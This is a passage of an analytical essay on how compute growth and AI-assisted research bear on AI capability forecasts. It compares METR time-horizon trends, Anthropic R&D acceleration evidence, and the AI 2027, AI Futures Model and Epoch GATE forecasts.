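Even if Anthropic's total compute is growing 5.2x a year, its R&D compute could grow 10x a year only if research's share of the total nearly doubled every year. That could not last long, and it is unlikely while customers are also demanding more compute. Faster growth in developers' own compute therefore explains some of the acceleration, but probably less than half.

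Measurement errors don't seem to explain the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

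A more basic problem is that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is evidence against an exact power law, but it makes the recent acceleration more impressive, because the leading models were already past the easy range. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025.

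The acceleration may still be smaller in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates of AI time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. A delay calculated for METR's tasks may therefore be a poor estimate of the delay for messier work.

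Reinforcement learning is a likely cause of the faster trend. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. Developers began with very little reinforcement learning (DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on compute for it when training R1), so they could expand it much faster than their total compute. According to 80,000 Hours, it now takes up most training compute, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. If reinforcement learning explains most of the acceleration, time horizons should soon grow more slowly, even before chips run short.

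The other main candidate explanation is AI's help with research, which would undermine the model more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings from inside Anthropic. Capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3x to 3x, and most of the increase is probably due to AI doing research. The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival alone can't explain the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at both organizations were also very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

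### If AI does the research

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, adding researchers, human or AI, would not speed up that progress. This rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without additional chips. They acknowledged this and offered their forecast only for the period before any such explosion.

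The paper's appendix includes a version of the model with human researchers, in which labor has a weight of about two-thirds in algorithmic progress and compute has one-third. If OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year, halving the growth rate of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% in this version instead of 50%, so including researchers changes the result little.

Adding AI researchers changes the doubling time more. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the estimated speedup from AI in coding rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, or about 7x at an annual rate. If all research labor grew that much faster, with compute growing 4x a year, the doubling time in this version would fall from 8.6 months to 5.4. That is still longer than 3.6 months, even though the assumption is generous, since coding is only part of research. AI research help and reinforcement learning probably both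 contributed to the 3.6-month doubling time.

In the same equations, with compute fixed, each 1% increase in research labor eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 0.64%. A software-only intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating, would therefore require each 1% gain in efficiency to add more than 1.6% to AI's research labor. Running more copies of the same AI on the same chips would add only about 1%, so the rest would have to come from the AI becoming a better researcher.

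In *Updates from METR report*, the forecasting researcher Davidson (2026) concludes that this last link is much stronger than he had thought. He also thinks a twofold speedup from additional labor rules out the view that compute is already a hard limit on research. But compute could become a hard limit later, and some algorithms may be discoverable only at larger training scales. He now expects AI to automate its own research sooner, but has raised his estimate of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

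Even without an intelligence explosion, a compute slowdown could delay AI capabilities much less than the original model predicts. If AI's contribution to research kept growing at the rate in those surveys, cutting compute growth from 4x to 2x a year would slow the growth of time horizons by about 27%, roughly half the effect in the original model. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because AI researchers need chips too.

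Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours. At the current pace, models would reach one-month tasks, about 170 working hours, in the second half of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins.

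## Compute in AI 2027, the AI Futures Model and Epoch's GATE

A compute slowdown around 2030 can delay AI only in forecasts that extend that far. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The same group's AI Futures Model and Epoch's GATE both cover decades, so their results depend more on what happens to compute after 2027.

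### AI 2027

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked out how much compute the scenario's leading company would have. Dean, one of the scenario's five authors, started from Epoch's finding that chip efficiency improves 1.35x a year. Like Epoch, Dean thought memory and packaging would limit chip production. Dean expected manufacturers to double their raw capacity for both every year, but took off a factor of 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which leaves about 1.65x. Together the two rates give

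1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2x a year

which Dean rounds to 2.25x. The world's compute stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company would also increase its share of the stock by about 1.5x a year, from 5% to between 15% and 20%. Its own compute would therefore grow 3.4x a year, or about 40x between December 2024 and December 2027. Elsewhere Dean gives a range of 20x to 40x for the leading companies in general.

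Most of the scenario's acceleration in 2027 comes from AI doing research, which needs compute for experiments. Dean forecasts that experiments' share of the leading company's compute will rise from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. Because total compute also grows, experiments would use about 500 times as much. The 4% figure is probably too low. Dean assigned 40% of OpenAI's 2024 compute to training runs, but Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only about 10% of its R&D compute spending. Experiments probably already used a large share of compute, which leaves less room for growth. Dean does call this part of the forecast a best guess.

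Dean used the 2024 Epoch report for the efficiency trend and to check who owned the world's chips. Epoch estimated that Meta and Microsoft each had 150,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024, and that Google and Amazon each had 400,000 to 1.4 million. Dean's figures fall in the middle of those ranges. The calculation doesn't use the report's 2e29 estimate for 2030 because the story ends in 2027.

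Even so, compute use grows much faster in the scenario than in Epoch's projection. Its training runs total 4e28 FLOP by December 2027, which 4x annual growth from mid-2024 would reach only in spring 2029. Dean also has US data centers using 50 GW for AI by then, compared with at most 30 GW in Epoch's current projection. Dean points out that 50 GW is only about 3.5% of US generating capacity, but that is little evidence of how quickly companies can build data centers and connect them.

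Dean expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25x a year after 2027. With chips still improving 1.35x a year, total compute production would grow about 1.7x a year, not far above Todd's 1.56x. Dean thought AI chips would need no more than about 40% of TSMC's relevant production lines by 2027. They already use more than that share of its most advanced capacity, so the shortage may arrive earlier than Dean expected.

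So far, compute and spending have kept up with the scenario or run ahead of it, but the largest training runs have not:

| Measure | Dean's projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the world's compute stock in 2025 | 2.1x | About 3x |
| Leading company's share around the end of 2025 | 9% | 10–15% (OpenAI) |
| World spending on AI data centers in 2026 | $600 billion | Close to $1 trillion a year |
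| Leading company's compute costs in 2026 | $40 billion | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter (Anthropic) |
| Largest training run | 4e27 FLOP by February 2026, 2e28 by March 2027 | Nearly 1e27 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The scenario had a developer finishing a 1e27 run in May 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, likewise judged compute growth mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest run. They estimated that progress across all their quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the estimate to 75%. A good compute forecast was therefore not enough to predict the pace of AI progress.

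### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the methods behind AI 2027 in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new model, which starts from METR's time-horizon trend. It defines an automated coder as AI that can replace a developer's whole coding staff. The forecasters guess the time horizon such an AI would need and extend the trend to that length. They then adjust the trend in three ways.

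The first adjustment slows the trend in time horizons, because each doubling takes longer once compute and staff grow more slowly. The second speeds it up, because AI's help with research makes each developer faster at running experiments. The third also speeds it up. The forecasters reason that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so doublings should get easier as time horizons grow.

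The third adjustment has a large effect. With the settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, an automated coder arrives in 2029 if doublings get easier and in 2034 if they don't. Slower compute growth matters less, as a comparison with the AI 2027 model shows. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the old model put a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone, in January 2027. The new one puts it in December 2031. The five-year difference breaks down roughly as follows:

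- AI speeds up research less before the milestone: two years.
- The leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly: one year.
- Research now requires compute for experiments as well as labor: one year.
- Other settings changed, mostly for the time-horizon trend: one year.

Compute therefore explains at most two of the five years, and only one of those comes from expecting compute growth to slow. The other comes from correcting an odd omission, since Dean had already called experiment compute an increasingly important bottleneck in a supplement to AI 2027.

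Lifland and Kokotajlo also estimate the effect. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allow for slower growth in compute and staff, the period runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, a delay of a year or less. The group also projects slowing compute growth in its later work *AI 2040*, which Todd cites.

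A slowdown in compute growth could still matter after coding is automated. From then on, progress in the model depends on AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. With median settings, if only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last, so more compute would be needed to keep the doublings from slowing. In 38% of simulations, each doubling is instead faster than the last, and AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips. The model doesn't include AI helping to design or produce chips, so AI progress in it cannot end a chip shortage.

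### What moved the dates in 2026

In December 2025, after adjusting for factors outside the model, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in 2030 and Lifland in mid-2032. By April 2026 their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives reasons unrelated to compute. METR had revised its measurements, new models had done well on them, and both forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

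In August the group began relying mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of this method has no compute term. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1x was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. The full model does include compute, but the group had not updated those inputs since December, even though one forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had become more optimistic about spending.

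The largest change came in November, after METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7x. Three months earlier, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November, even with the most aggressive version of their model. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

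One of their new estimates keeps the old model but discards every simulation that doesn't show a 1.7x speedup in November 2026. The remaining simulations have a median date of February 2027. That date deserves little confidence, because it comes from the extreme cases of a model that had just made a badly wrong prediction. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The group changed its dates in 2026 because of faster progress in coding and, later, evidence that AI speeds up research, not because of changed compute assumptions. But the strength of the November evidence depends partly on compute. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The estimated speedup also drops from about 2x to 1.4x when other companies' models are included.

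METR did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments, as Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress depends on both research labor and R&D compute:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its past trend implies, software would improve about 1.37x as fast. Overall progress would be about 1.24x as fast with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very likely added compute, because chips become more valuable when researchers can test more ideas. In a second post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he concludes that the added compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

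Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI would still be the original cause. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because a company can increase its experiment compute faster than usual only while it can find more chips. The part of the acceleration that comes from extra compute would therefore fade in a compute slowdown.

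Tadepalli also doubts reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them several times faster. He calculates that if the speedup were sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its best models. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies a speedup of only about 1.3x. But GPT-5.2 was already a useful research assistant, and this estimate leaves out the help it provided. Researchers would presumably give up more compute if the alternative were no AI.

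### GATE

In AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model, forecasters choose how fast compute grows. In Epoch's economic model, growth depends on how much the world decides to invest. The paper *GATE* (2025) describes a loop that starts with investment in chips, chip factories, data centers and research. Effective compute then changes each year for three reasons:

change in effective compute = gains from better software − worn-out or obsolete chips + new chips

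Better software makes every existing chip more useful, whereas better hardware designs improve only newly bought chips. The world loses about 30% of its AI hardware to wear and obsolescence each year. Hardware and software efficiency both improve with research spending, and each can face diminishing returns.

Developers then use part of the effective compute to train larger models, which can automate more kinds of tasks, and part to run them. Running a model for longer can partly make up for a smaller training run. In the paper's example, 100 times more compute at runtime makes a model trained with 1e30 FLOP as capable as one trained with 1e31.

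The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of this combined figure, from the point where automation takes off to the point where it is complete. If, for example, automation takes off at 1e30 FLOP and is complete at 1e35, each tenfold increase automates another fifth of the tasks that AI could not yet do at 1e30.

Automation raises output because AI systems act as additional workers alongside people and machines. Part of that output pays for more chips and research, which lead to further automation. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest and how to divide compute between training and running models, to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

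In GATE, buying chips faster costs disproportionately more because factories and suppliers need time to expand. With illustrative settings (a cost exponent of 3 and a scale parameter of 1), adding new compute at a yearly rate equal to the whole existing stock raises the price per chip to 2.3 times normal, and adding it three times as fast raises the price to 7 times normal. GATE also assumes that progress in hardware and software slows as each approaches a physical or mathematical ceiling, and that waste heat limits the world's usable compute to 2e38 FLOP a year, equivalent to about 7 quadrillion H100s.

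None of these corresponds directly to the 2030 report's limits on power and chips. The heat limit is far beyond anything developers could build this decade, and GATE represents all other scarcity as a higher price. In GATE, a sufficiently rich investor can always get more chips now by paying more, whereas in the lead-time argument the investor still has to wait for a factory. Software research in GATE also depends on money and has no separate requirement for experiment compute. A chip shortage would therefore slow software in GATE only by reducing the money available for research, while in the AI Futures Model it slows experiments directly.

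GATE's default settings imply that investing $25 trillion right away would be optimal, about 25 times what the world now spends on AI chips and data centers in a year. Epoch's Edelman and Ho doubt this because the returns are so uncertain, which the basic version of GATE ignores. Its planner is assumed to know exactly how much compute automation requires, and it counts every benefit to society, including those no investor could collect. The paper offers optional settings for uncertainty and for benefits that investors ignore, and both would lower investment. The $25 trillion is therefore better read as a measure of how valuable full automation would be than as a spending forecast.

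The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings put AGI in 2034. That date depends heavily on a guess about how much effective compute full automation requires. If effective compute grows 2.25x a year after a slowdown, each tenfold increase in the requirement adds 2.8 years, so a thousandfold increase adds more than eight.

### Erdil's case for much longer timelines

Ege Erdil, who worked on GATE, nevertheless argued for multi-decade timelines in an essay that Epoch published in 2025. He doubts that AI can rapidly improve its own software without much more hardware, because research depends on experiments as well as ideas. He also expects that abilities in which AI is still weak, such as working independently for long periods, will need far more compute and data.

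Erdil could accept GATE's loop but reject its 2034 date by assuming that full automation needs more compute or that investors will commit to it more slowly. He disagrees more fundamentally with the AI Futures Project, because in many of its simulations AI research speeds up enough that chip limits matter much less.

The 2026 evidence counts against the first part of his case, though less so if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute. It is weak evidence about the second part, because METR studied AI's contribution to AI research, and Tadepalli notes that superhuman AI researchers might still lack the data to become equally good at other work. Forecasters could therefore agree that AI research will be automated in 2027 and still disagree by decades about when AI will automate everything else.

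### How the three models treat compute

| Model | What sets compute growth | Whether AI can speed its own progress | What happens if compute slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | A forecast of chip efficiency, chip production and the leading company's share | Yes, very strongly during 2027 | Little, because the story ends before the expected slowdown |
| AI Futures Model | The forecasters' projections, with growth slowing over time | Yes, through coding and research taste, but not chip production | Experiments and training grow more slowly, which delays milestones unless AI's help with research makes up for it |
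| GATE | Investment, which depends on output, prices and expected benefits | Mostly indirectly, by raising output that can pay for more chips and research | Automation and output grow more slowly, leaving less money to invest |
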